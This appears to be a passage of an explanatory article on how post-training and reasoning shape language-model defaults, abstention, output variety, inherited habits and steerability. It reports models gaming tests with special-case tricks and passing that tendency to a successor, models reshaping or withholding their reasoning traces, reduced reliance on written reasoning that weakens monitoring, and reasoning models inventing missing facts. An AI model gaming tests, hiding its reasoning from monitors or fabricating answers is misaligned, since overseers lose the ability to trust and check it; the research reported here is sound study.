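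Until recently, models followed requests about the form of their reasoning even less often. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a benchmark of more than 13,000 tasks from OpenAI and several universities. Each task asked a model to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning trace, such as avoiding certain words, changing the style or inserting a phrase. The 13 models complied in between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of cases, probably because checkable rewards depend on the answer, so following an instruction about the trace does not increase the reward.

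Newer models comply much more often with requests to change their reasoning traces. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports OpenAI's compliance rates for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens as 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI regards this as a drawback, because researchers can rely less on a trace that a model can reshape on request. The default style of reasoning thus went from almost fixed to largely adjustable within a few releases.

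### When "I don't know" would be the right answer

Reasoning training also affects whether a model says that it can't answer a question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. The main measure is how often a model abstains when it should, meaning that it gives no definite answer. Abstention was judged by a small language model, which was 88 per cent accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

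Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. On average, the reasoning models abstained from answering 24 per cent less. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on. When a word problem lacked the information needed to solve it, they often invented the missing facts.

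The researchers limited the reasoning to about 4,000 tokens and then forced an answer, but running out of tokens probably does not explain why the models failed to conclude that a question had no answer. When the researchers raised s1.1's limit in stages from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention did not improve on one set of mathematics questions and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they varied its reasoning effort, so the pattern may not hold for every model.

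Both of these reasoning models learned from traces that other models had written. To isolate the effect of checkable rewards, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO made it abstain more often on most kinds of question, though not when the context lacked necessary details. Training on checkable rewards then made it abstain less often.

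Such rewards might discourage a model from saying "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, including an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability q of being right scores q on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small q is. If a wrong answer instead lost c points, abstaining would be better whenever q was below c/(1 + c), which is 50 per cent for c = 1. Kirichenko and colleagues also suspect that the reward is responsible, but they did not test this by training a model with a different one.

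Reasoning models often seem to notice that something is wrong with a question. In AbstentionBench, their reasoning traces expressed more doubt than their final answers, which remained definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to indicate when it isn't. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that detect a missing premise early and then speculate at length about what the user meant.

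A system prompt that described when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models do so more often, without much needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues still believe that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty and that a prompt can't fix this. That seems too strong, given the doubts in the models' reasoning traces. At least part of the ability is present, but the habit of ending with a definite answer keeps it from showing in the reply.

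Writing out steps doesn't have to make a model overconfident. An earlier study, *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), found that models abstained more appropriately when the prompt combined step-by-step reasoning with an explicit clause about abstaining. The clause may account for much of the improvement, but the result suggests that the drop in abstention on AbstentionBench comes from what reasoning training rewards or copies rather than from reasoning itself.

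### Hard problems without written steps

The large losses in the Olmo experiment come from a model with 7 billion parameters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reported in December 2026 that the strongest models now depend less on written steps. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as a problem for oversight because people and programs that check on a model often rely on its written reasoning.

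Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both estimates come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The test measured what Astra can do without writing anything down, so it doesn't show how often the model skips the steps unprompted. But if accuracy depends less on long written reasoning, developers have less reason to train models to produce it.

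## Which training stage creates a default, and how it passes to later models

Models learn to produce long reasoning traces by imitating examples and being rewarded for answers that can be checked, without anyone comparing answers. Yet people often blame RLHF for models' other defaults and for the loss of variety that comes with them. Testing this claim requires saved copies of the same model from before and after each training stage, which early comparisons lacked. For instance, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared OpenAI's later models with davinci, but commenters pointed out that davinci was not the pretrained model those later models were built on.

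### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos and colleagues had such copies. Their experiment on switching off reasoning was part of a larger comparison of 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. One is the pretrained model, and the others come from three lines of training that start from it:

- The Think line learned from traces by two other reasoning models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
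- The Instruct line went through the same three stages. Its 2.2 million or so fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning traces and came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how many percentage points of variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, with the pretrained model's variety set at 100. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

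| Task | Think: fine-tuning | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Kept by RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 93% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 95% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | −73 | −7 | +9 | −73 | −4 | 0 | 105% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 | 103% |
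| News summaries | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 | 71% |
| General requests (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | +9 | −47 | −15 | −2 | 76% |
| Story writing | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 100% |

On average, the Think models lost 62 per cent of the original variety at supervised fine-tuning and 4 per cent at DPO, while the Instruct models lost 38 and 23 per cent. Both kept roughly a third overall, whereas the RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent.

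The answers became more alike in content, though not in wording. In story writing, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in the finetuned Think model, while variety in meaning fell by almost two thirds.

### Data or method

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the training data. Both lines used the same methods in the same order, so the methods alone can't explain why DPO removed so much more from one than the other. They believe the Think line narrowed so sharply at fine-tuning because its examples came from only two teachers, whose training was related.

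Their best evidence is that the same fine-tuning method reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another. Fine-tuning for the Think line left 38 per cent of the pretrained model's variety. Fine-tuning for the Instruct line started from that Think checkpoint and raised the figure to 62 per cent. This gain of 24 points is easy to miss in the table, where it appears as a loss of 38 points from the pretrained model.

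The data explain less about how narrow the models ended up, since both lines finished at about the same level. Karouzos and colleagues accept this and conclude that the data determine when and how sharply a model narrows, but not how far. The two datasets also differed in more than their number of sources, and nobody has yet varied only the number of teachers while keeping the prompts the same.

A stage's measured effect also depends on which stages ran before it. Suppose either of two stages alone would cut variety to 40 per cent of the original, and the other could then cut it no further. Whichever ran first would appear to cause the whole loss. The 4 per cent loss at DPO in the Think line is therefore poor evidence that DPO is harmless. In the Instruct line, which still had variety to lose, DPO removed more than a third of what remained.

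In OLMo 2 7B, an older model from the same developer, the loss of variety was spread more evenly across training stages. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how surprising each further answer was, given the earlier ones, at four points in the model's training. Variety fell at all three stages (fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning) on two sets of prompts. The researchers had registered these comparisons in advance, and all three were statistically significant.

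Reinforcement learning appears to reduce variety only slightly in the Olmo 3 results, partly because it changed the RL-Zero models so little. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems, compared with 56 per cent for the pretrained model and 93 per cent for Think. The variant trained with general rewards did improve on general requests, where a judge model preferred its answers to the pretrained model's in 77 per cent of comparisons, but its variety fell from 0.319 to 0.155, almost as low as Think's 0.146. In programming, however, a variant with longer training solved about two thirds of the HumanEval problems with no loss of overall variety, although its correct programs became more alike.

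These results don't test RLHF in the strict sense, because no stage of Olmo 3's training used a reward model fitted to human choices. Even its DPO pairs were synthetic or judged by GPT models. RLHF may still have contributed to the large loss at fine-tuning, since OpenAI used it to train GPT-4, one of the teachers, and Olmo 3 may have learned some of the resulting narrowness.

### A comparison of writing style in 17 models

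Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, looked at particular habits instead of overall variety and found no significant effect of RLHF. The study covers 17 models, four of them small ones trained for the purpose, and 24 features such as headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". For each feature f, Mahapatra divided its frequency in a model's output by its frequency in a sample of training text:

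AR(f) = P_model(f) / P_text(f)

This ratio averaged 31 for bullet points and 0.03 for semicolons across the 13 existing models. Mahapatra compared four pretrained models with their post-trained versions to isolate the effect of post-training.

| Model | Had RLHF | Average ratio before | Average ratio after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | no | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | yes | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
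| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | no | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The high p-values do not rule out alignment training as the cause of the "AI voice", although Mahapatra concludes that they do. A p-value of 0.26 means that if post-training had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The test did not detect an effect, but three of the four averages more than doubled. The average rose for one of the two models with RLHF and fell slightly for the other, which is too little evidence for a conclusion about RLHF.

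The average ratio also depends heavily on single features and on the choice of comparison text. Headings were 2,097 times as frequent in the post-trained OLMo model's output as in the comparison text, and this one feature accounts for more than four fifths of the model's average. The comparison text, a sample of the Dolma collection, contains almost no Markdown headings. Against the study's other sample, from the Pile collection, the same output would have had a ratio of about 2.6.

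Mahapatra's alternative explanation deserves more weight. All 15 prompts asked for expository essays on subjects such as remote work or renewable energy, and formal essays contain more headings and lists than writing in general. Once a text has a heading, more structure tends to follow. If this explanation is right, a pretrained model should show the same style when a prompt calls for it, and to some extent it does. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" 178 times as often as the comparison text.

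*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that giving pretrained models opening words typical of post-trained ones reduced the number of plausible next steps in a similar way. Part of the default is therefore already present after pretraining, and post-training makes the model start in that style without a prompt to do so. This fits the formula for the optimum, which only reweights answers that the reference model could already give.

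Post-training can also weaken a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics. The pretrained version used 28 pieces of Markdown formatting in about 8,200 words, and the post-trained one used 5 in about 9,200. Em dashes fell from 0.49 per thousand words to none, while an OpenAI model in the same study used 14 per thousand. The paper concludes that RLHF determines whether a habit grows or weakens. But the pretrained Llama's rate amounts to only four dashes, the comparison doesn't separate RLHF from the rest of post-training, and the study had no pretrained version of OpenAI's model to compare. The results do show that post-training does not always add formatting.

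### How much of the lost variety was error

A model that gives 16 different answers to a sum is varied because most of them are wrong. Losing that kind of variety is an improvement, and Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the narrowing it explains. They measured variety among all answers (D_a) and among correct answers only (D_c). The share of the narrowing that remains among correct answers is

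(D_c before − D_c after) / (D_a before − D_a after)

The reported figures are 83.4 per cent for IFEval (a test of following instructions with checkable requirements), 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent for the programming test MBPP, and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval.

The published MBPP figure of 38 per cent conflicts with the paper's detailed results. In the Think line, D_a fell from 0.291 to 0.089 and D_c from 0.196 to 0.064, so the share of the narrowing found among correct programs is 0.132/0.202, or 65 per cent. For Instruct it is 62 per cent. The 38 per cent looks like the share due to errors. If so, most of the narrowing on MBPP was among correct programs. This is consistent with a separate measure of program structure, on which the average difference between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 to 0.59, where 1 means that two programs have nothing in common.

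These shares are rough estimates. D_c requires at least two correct answers, so the pretrained model's value comes mainly from problems easy enough for it to solve. IFEval counts any answer that meets the stated requirements as correct, even if the texts differ widely, so errors could not have explained much of the narrowing there.

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) studies the same problem in games, comparing a model's variety with the most it could have at its level of accuracy. Suppose a position has three good moves and five bad ones. A player who chooses at random uses all eight, and a perfect player can still use three. Playing perfectly requires giving up the five bad moves, but always making the same good move is a further loss that accuracy doesn't require. During fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, variety fell steeply in the first few passes through the data, faster than accuracy improved.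 A modified form of the training kept more variety at similar accuracy, so at least some of the loss was avoidable.

Another defence of preference training is that earlier studies overlooked the length of answers, as Cheng, Tian and Xu argue in *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*. If training halves the uncertainty per token but doubles the number of tokens, the total uncertainty stays the same. This is a fair objection to studies that only average over tokens. It is weaker against the two Olmo studies, because Karouzos and colleagues compared whole answers and found that length did not explain the differences, and *I've Seen How This Goes* matched answers by length.

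A loss of variety can be justified as the removal of errors only where there is a correct answer. Readers may well accept the loss in stories, since a judge model preferred the finished Think model's stories to the pretrained model's in 97 per cent of comparisons. But variety also fell by 78 per cent on contested questions of value, where an answer isn't wrong just because it takes a different view.

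### How the goblins got into GPT-5.5

OpenAI's audit of goblin references in its models follows one habit from its origin into a later model, whereas the stage comparisons show only where variety disappears. The company first counted the references in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and a safety researcher asked to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in a check on verbal tics. The rise seemed harmless until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one user's example: "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

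OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to the Nerdy personality, which produced two thirds of them, and to a reward that favoured creatures in its answers. The system prompt for that personality asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Mother Jones attributes the reward to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account doesn't state whether people or another model supplied the judgements. The case is therefore evidence that a biased reward can create a habit, but not that human raters prefer answers that mention goblins.

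During training, the habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, but it is less clear how much ordinary users of GPT-5.4 saw it. According to *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a personal blog post, use of "goblin" rose by 3,881 per cent under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but fell by 3 per cent under the default personality. GPT-5.5 is better evidence of spread, because it never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4.

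OpenAI explains the spread as a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more frequent in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These findings support the fourth step. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without those examples, so the fifth step is plausible but untested.

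OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered examples containing them out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. For its coding tool Codex, the company added an instruction never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The published account predates any model trained with the changes, so it doesn't show whether they removed the habit or whether the instruction only hid it.

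A simple model shows why removing the reward might not be enough. Let f(t) be the share of answers with the tic in model generation t, and h its share in human writing. Let w be the share of fine-tuning examples that come from the previous model, and m the factor by which reinforcement learning multiplies the tic. While the tic is rare,

f(t+1) = m · [w · f(t) + (1 − w) · h]

If m · w is greater than 1, the tic becomes more common in every generation. With w = 0.8 and m = 1.5, it eventually grows by about 20 per cent per generation. With m = 1.1, it levels off at 1.8 times the human rate. If developers then remove the reward, m falls to 1, but the excess over the human rate shrinks by only a fifth per generation, so it takes about three generations to halve. Filtering the examples stops one model from passing the tic to the next. These values of w and m are invented, since OpenAI published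 neither.

### What one generation passes to the next

Habits that are harder to spot than goblins could spread by the same route. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the behaviour developers choose for current models will strongly influence much more capable ones. It calls the most direct route "direct inertia", in which one model passes on its behaviour without any deliberate human choice. Developers keep a model's successful answers and reasoning traces and train the next model on them. Later models can also learn from what people write online about "Claude" or "ChatGPT" and take on the behaviour described there.

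Forethought argues that these examples can pass on a model's character even if developers select them only because they solve problems, and cites an experiment on cheating. Researchers told a model to look for special-case tricks that would pass a test without solving the problem, and kept only the reasoning traces in which it didn't use one. They then trained a second model on those traces, without the original instruction. The second model still picked up the tendency to cheat. The traces had contained thoughts about cheating even where no cheating followed. In another experiment, a student model picked up its teacher's positive attitude towards a subject even though researchers had told a filtering model which attitude to look for.

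These results suggest that filtering works better for some habits than for others. Developers can find every use of "goblin" with a simple search, but they can't use a word list to identify a tendency to agree with the user or to reach a definite answer too soon. Forethought expects developers to overcome inertia easily when a behaviour is noticeable and narrow, because they can write training data against it, but expects more difficulty with general attitudes and goals.

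A default can also persist after developers have found a way to remove it, because people have come to depend on it. Users get used to a model's manner, which Forethought cites as a reason why OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o. Companies that build software on a model may also rely on its default behaviour. For example, they may leave out their own filter because they assume the model will refuse plainly harmful requests.

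There is some evidence against strong inheritance. Text-davinci-002 favoured the number 97, and its successor did not. The Instruct line of Olmo 3 started from a checkpoint that had lost most of its variety, and regained variety after a single round of fine-tuning on different data. Post-training also removes most of the bad behaviour that models pick up from reading about misaligned AI, as Forethought acknowledges. The argument would be weaker still if general attitudes proved as easy to change as the behaviours in these examples, or if developers drew training data from many unrelated models and from people.

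To test directly whether a model inherits habits through training data, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a pretrained model on the same prompts, one with an older model's answers and the other with answers written by people. They would then give both copies the same preference training. If the older model's habits were equally common in both copies afterwards, this inheritance would matter little.

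## What happens when an instruction contradicts a default

A user who dislikes a model's habit can tell the model to stop. If the model puts lists in nearly every answer but drops them on request, it only has a strong default. If it keeps writing lists after the request, it has also lost steerability, the ability to adopt a behaviour or view when explicitly told to. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give the example of a model that suggests a recipe with animal products when it knows nothing about the user, which is reasonable as long as it switches once it learns that the user is vegan.

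Training that strengthens a default can keep making a model less likely to follow a contrary instruction long after the default has stopped visibly changing, unless it also makes the model respond more strongly to instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes lists in 98 per cent of its answers, which is odds of 49 to 1, and that an instruction to avoid lists divides those odds by 1,000. The odds fall to 0.049, so lists appear in fewer than 5 per cent of answers. If further training raises the original odds to a million to one, the share of answers with lists rises from 98 to 99.9999 per cent without the instruction, which few users would notice. But if the instruction still divides the odds by 1,000, they remain 1,000 to 1 in favour of a list, and the model almost always ignores the instruction.

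### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested this by training models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism and comfort with uncertainty. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, for a total of twelve runs per model and method. They held back 1,536 questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

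The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. At intervals during training, they put the test questions to the models in two ways. With a neutral prompt, they only asked the model to choose, which revealed its default. With a steering prompt, they described one side as a principle, such as putting personal autonomy first, and told the model to follow it even against its own recommendation. They steered towards each side in turn and counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions, so a model that gives the same answer whatever the instruction scores zero.

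Fine-tuning made the trained side Llama's default on 100 per cent of the test questions and reduced the share of steerable questions from 88 to 0.9 per cent. The steerable share was also about 1 per cent on work and family questions, so the model had learned a preference that carried over to new subjects.

All the training used multiple-choice questions, but the researchers also asked the models to answer in their own words, and a judge model rated those answers from 1 to 7. The second column of the table rates the models' default answers, where 4 means balanced and 7 means full support for the trained side. The third column rates their answers when instructed to take the opposite side, where 4 means the answer favours neither side and 7 means full obedience.

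| Training updates (Llama 3.1) | Default, own words | Told to take the opposite side, own words | Steerable multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.28 | 88% |
| 48 | 5.54 | 5.94 | 27% |
| 1,314 | 6.11 | 4.89 | 0.7% |
| End of training | 6.09 | 5.12 | 0.9% |

When the models wrote freely, about three quarters of the shift in the default came in the first 48 updates, and most of the loss of obedience came later. Obedience on multiple-choice questions fell much sooner and further. Even at the end, a model told to take the opposite side still leaned toward that side in free writing, although it almost never picked that side's option from a pair. The 0.9 per cent figure therefore applies to the format used in training and overstates the loss elsewhere.

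The DPO runs show most clearly that a model's default and its steerability can change separately. After every DPO run, GPT-4.1 mini almost always took the trained side by default. But steerability stayed above 80 per cent with a penalty strength β of 2 and fell below 25 per cent with β = 0.05. (Dierking and colleagues use the inverse of β.) A developer who checked only the default would have seen no difference between these models. Developers usually set β at 0.1 or lower, so the run that lost most of its steerability is closer to normal practice.

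In the RLHF runs, 52 per cent of answers were on the trained side at β = 0.2, and 92 per cent were at β = 0.001. The researchers also added disagreement to the preference data by reversing some of the labels. At β = 0.001, reversing a quarter of them made no real difference, with 93 per cent of answers still on the trained side, but reversing 45 per cent lowered the share to 70 per cent.

The amplification formula helps explain this last result. The reward models trained on nearly even data scored the two sides only about 0.01 apart, but at β = 0.001 that gap multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The trained model should therefore adopt whichever side scores higher on a given question. On average, these reward models scored the majority's side higher on about two thirds of the held-out questions, close to the 70 per cent default.

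One RLHF result contradicts the idea that a stronger penalty protects steerability. When the models answered in their own words, those trained with the stronger penalty (β = 0.1) were less steerable than those trained with β = 0.001, scoring 4.31 against 5.38 on the seven-point scale. A likely reason is that the penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two options, so the rest of the model's behaviour could change. The original model put more than 90 per cent of its probability on the two answer letters, while the models trained with β = 0.1 put only 13 per cent there, a drop that the penalty didn't measure.

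### Whether a model can't or won't

A trained model might ignore an instruction because it can't tell which answer expresses the requested view, or because it can tell but gives the other answer anyway. To distinguish the two, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked the model which option expressed it, using a prompt that otherwise matched the steering prompt. They counted a question as recognised only if the model chose correctly for both sides. When the model didn't follow the instructions, they called it a "won't" failure if the model had recognised the question and a "can't" failure if it hadn't.

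By this test, most failures were of the "can't" kind. Fine-tuning reduced the share of questions that Llama recognised from 76 to 11 per cent, and steering rarely worked on questions that a model didn't recognise.

The researchers then took the fully trained Llama models and trained them further on recognition questions alone, without any steering prompts. Recognition rose to 94 per cent and steerability to 95 per cent, while the trained side remained the default on 90 per cent of questions. This suggests that developers can restore obedience without giving up the default they want. (Stance-distribution matching, which the same paper proposes, changes the default itself.)

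The practical result is more convincing than the label "can't". A model that habitually chose the trained side of any pair would fail the recognition test even if it could still tell the sides apart. The score of 11 per cent is below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, since each question requires two correct answers. The models' own words also show that some of the ability survived.

Following an instruction also does not seem to require recognition as measured here. Before any training, Llama followed both instructions on 88 per cent of questions but recognised only 76 per cent, so on at least 12 per cent it followed both instructions without passing the recognition test.

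A second experiment by Dierking and colleagues further weakens the link between recognition and steerability. They used Pew Research Center opinion surveys to train Llama towards the majority view of one group, such as very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. After this training, steerability on political questions fell from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. Training on recognition questions then raised steerability and recognition to 66 and 64 per cent respectively. Recognition training clearly helps, but the researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording.

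The recovery also had side effects. After recognition training on the cultural questions, seven of the twelve Llama models put less than a fifth of their probability on the answer letters. When the models wrote freely, the judge accepted an average of 87 per cent of their answers as valid, but only 21 per cent of the worst model's.

All of these runs were deliberately one-sided, and the researchers ran each setting only once. Commercial models learn from many kinds of data, much of which rewards following varied instructions. The experiments show that preference training can damage steerability, but researchers have to test finished models directly to find out how often those models ignore instructions.

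### Requests that break with convention

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests finished models on requests that conflict with the conventions of fine-tuning data. The benchmark has eight types of request and 1,012 items, half in English and half in Chinese. In one item, the model must give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without using separate paragraphs or a numbered or bulleted list. In others, it must write code without comments, make a set number of spelling mistakes in each sentence, or answer exactly five of ten easy questions correctly. Judge models scored the replies and agreed with human experts in 98 per cent of the cases used to check them.

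The table shows some of the English scores, in per cent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so they belong to an older generation.

| Model | Overall | Unusual formatting | Deliberate errors | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2 | 47.5 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 71.7 | 32.6 | 65.9 |
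| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 54.2 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 30.8 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 49.2 | 31.3 | 57.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 40.3 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 30.4 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 27.0 |

OpenAI's o3-high had the best overall score and Qwen3 30B Instruct the worst. On formatting, even the best model failed more than a quarter of the items, and Claude 4 Opus failed more than half. But a low score doesn't prove that a default caused the failures, because the researchers didn't record what each model did without the instruction. Some instructions are also hard to follow for other reasons. A model told to get exactly five of ten questions right has to keep count as well as overcome a habit of answering correctly.

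*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) proposes a measure that removes some of this ambiguity. It considers only the questions that a model answers correctly under an ordinary instruction, and gives the share of them on which the model still produces the correct answer when told to deviate:

failure rate = P(correct answer when told to deviate | correct answer under the ordinary instruction)

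Not knowing the answer doesn't affect a model's rate, so the rate allows a fairer comparison between strong and weak models. But it still doesn't show whether a model is following a habit or has difficulty carrying out the unusual request.

### What reasoning changes

Zhang, Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering helps models follow unusual instructions. The larger Qwen3 model scored 13.9 points higher in its Thinking version than in its Instruct version, which answers without a reasoning trace. Almost all of this gain came from unusual formatting and deliberate errors, which together account for 13.8 points. On the other six types, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. (This calculation uses 99 English formatting items and 41 for code without comments. The paper's own table seems to have swapped the two, because the published overall scores work out only with these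 numbers.)

The pattern makes sense if reasoning lets the model plan, for example by settling on a layout or deciding which five answers to get wrong before it writes anything the user will see. But the Thinking and Instruct versions are separate releases, so their training may differ in other ways. The researchers also ran Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, and the overall score again fell when it was off.

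On flawed questions, the Thinking version scored 5.9 per cent and the Instruct version 34.8 per cent. One example asks how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days if they make 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a good reply points out that none is right. The smaller Qwen3 model showed the same drop, and both models showed it in Chinese too.

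Such a prompt contains no instruction to look for mistakes, so a model that misses one hasn't disobeyed. The failure resembles the result from AbstentionBench, in which reasoning models gave definite answers to questions that had none. Reasoning seems to help models meet an unusual requirement that the user states, but it seems to make them worse at spotting problems the user hasn't mentioned.

On code without comments, the larger Thinking model scored 79.7 per cent in English, behind the Instruct model's 85.4, but led by 82.9 to 70.7 in Chinese. The English scores show that reasoning doesn't always improve obedience, but they differ by only about two of the 41 items.

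### How much a default costs in newer models

Simple requests for a style usually succeed. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Qwen3.7-Max, 20 prompts with and without a requested format. Every model adopted the format at least 18 times when asked and at most five times otherwise. This was a small check on the method of a larger study, and 18 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 70 to 97 per cent. But Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found similar results with 41 pairs of requirements. Their eight models followed a single requirement at least 94 per cent of the time when nothing opposed it.

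The models in Jalal-Kamali's study were less obedient when the request concerned their reasoning. When pressed to reveal the reasoning behind an answer, GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld the reasoning in 99 of 100 cases, while the other five models never did. When told to leave ethical considerations out of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 complied under protest in 17 of 100 cases and refused in 8. These look like refusals that the developers trained or at least tolerate, and they have little in common with a failure to drop bullet points.

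Tests with harder formatting requests show how much the default matters. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) first recorded the features of ten models' answers to 910 questions asked without formatting instructions. The models then answered the same questions under instructions that each contained three formatting requirements. A ban on bullets, for example, opposes a model's default if its first answer contained bullets, and otherwise agrees with it.

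When Qwen3.6-27B received these requirements one at a time, it satisfied 91.3 per cent of those that agreed with its free answer and 86.8 per cent of those that opposed it. It therefore failed about one and a half times as often on the opposing requirements (13.2 per cent against 8.7). With all three requirements in the same prompt, the success rates were 87.3 and 84.1 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because it is easy to obey a ban on something one wouldn't have done anyway. A single free answer also may not reflect a model's usual behaviour.

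The results look much worse on Gao and colleagues' main measure, "sustained correction". Their ten models, all with reasoning switched on, achieved it in between 34 per cent (Qwen3 235B Thinking) and 65 per cent (Kimi K3) of cases. A model succeeds only if it satisfies an opposing requirement in every instruction where that requirement appears, whatever the other requirements are. The score also averages over single requirements, pairs and groups of three.

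Ordinary failures add up quickly under such a rule. If Qwen3.6-27B satisfied each opposing requirement 84 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, it would satisfy two together 71 per cent of the time and three together 59 per cent of the time. It actually satisfied single requirements 67 per cent of the time. The researchers had also kept only the harder instructions. The low scores could therefore come from a model that usually follows instructions but sometimes fails, so they don't prove that it has a default it can't override.

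Adding a general prompt was enough to prevent some of these slips. Gao and colleagues told the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B to identify every requirement, plan a minimal layout, leave out anything unrequested and check its draft. The share of answers that met all three requirements rose from 52.8 to 65.2 per cent.

Defaults appear to interfere more with following instructions in long coding tasks. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 60 programming tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules on matters such as code style, workflow and tool use. The researchers identified which rules opposed the models' defaults by rerunning tasks without a rule and observing what the models did, and used their own judgement where they lacked such evidence. All 12 models scored lower on the opposing rules than on the full set, by 3.6 to 7.4 points.

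This comparison understates the gap because the full set includes the opposing rules. If they make up a share w of all verdicts, the gap between the other rules and the opposing ones is

(overall score − score on opposing rules) / (1 − w)

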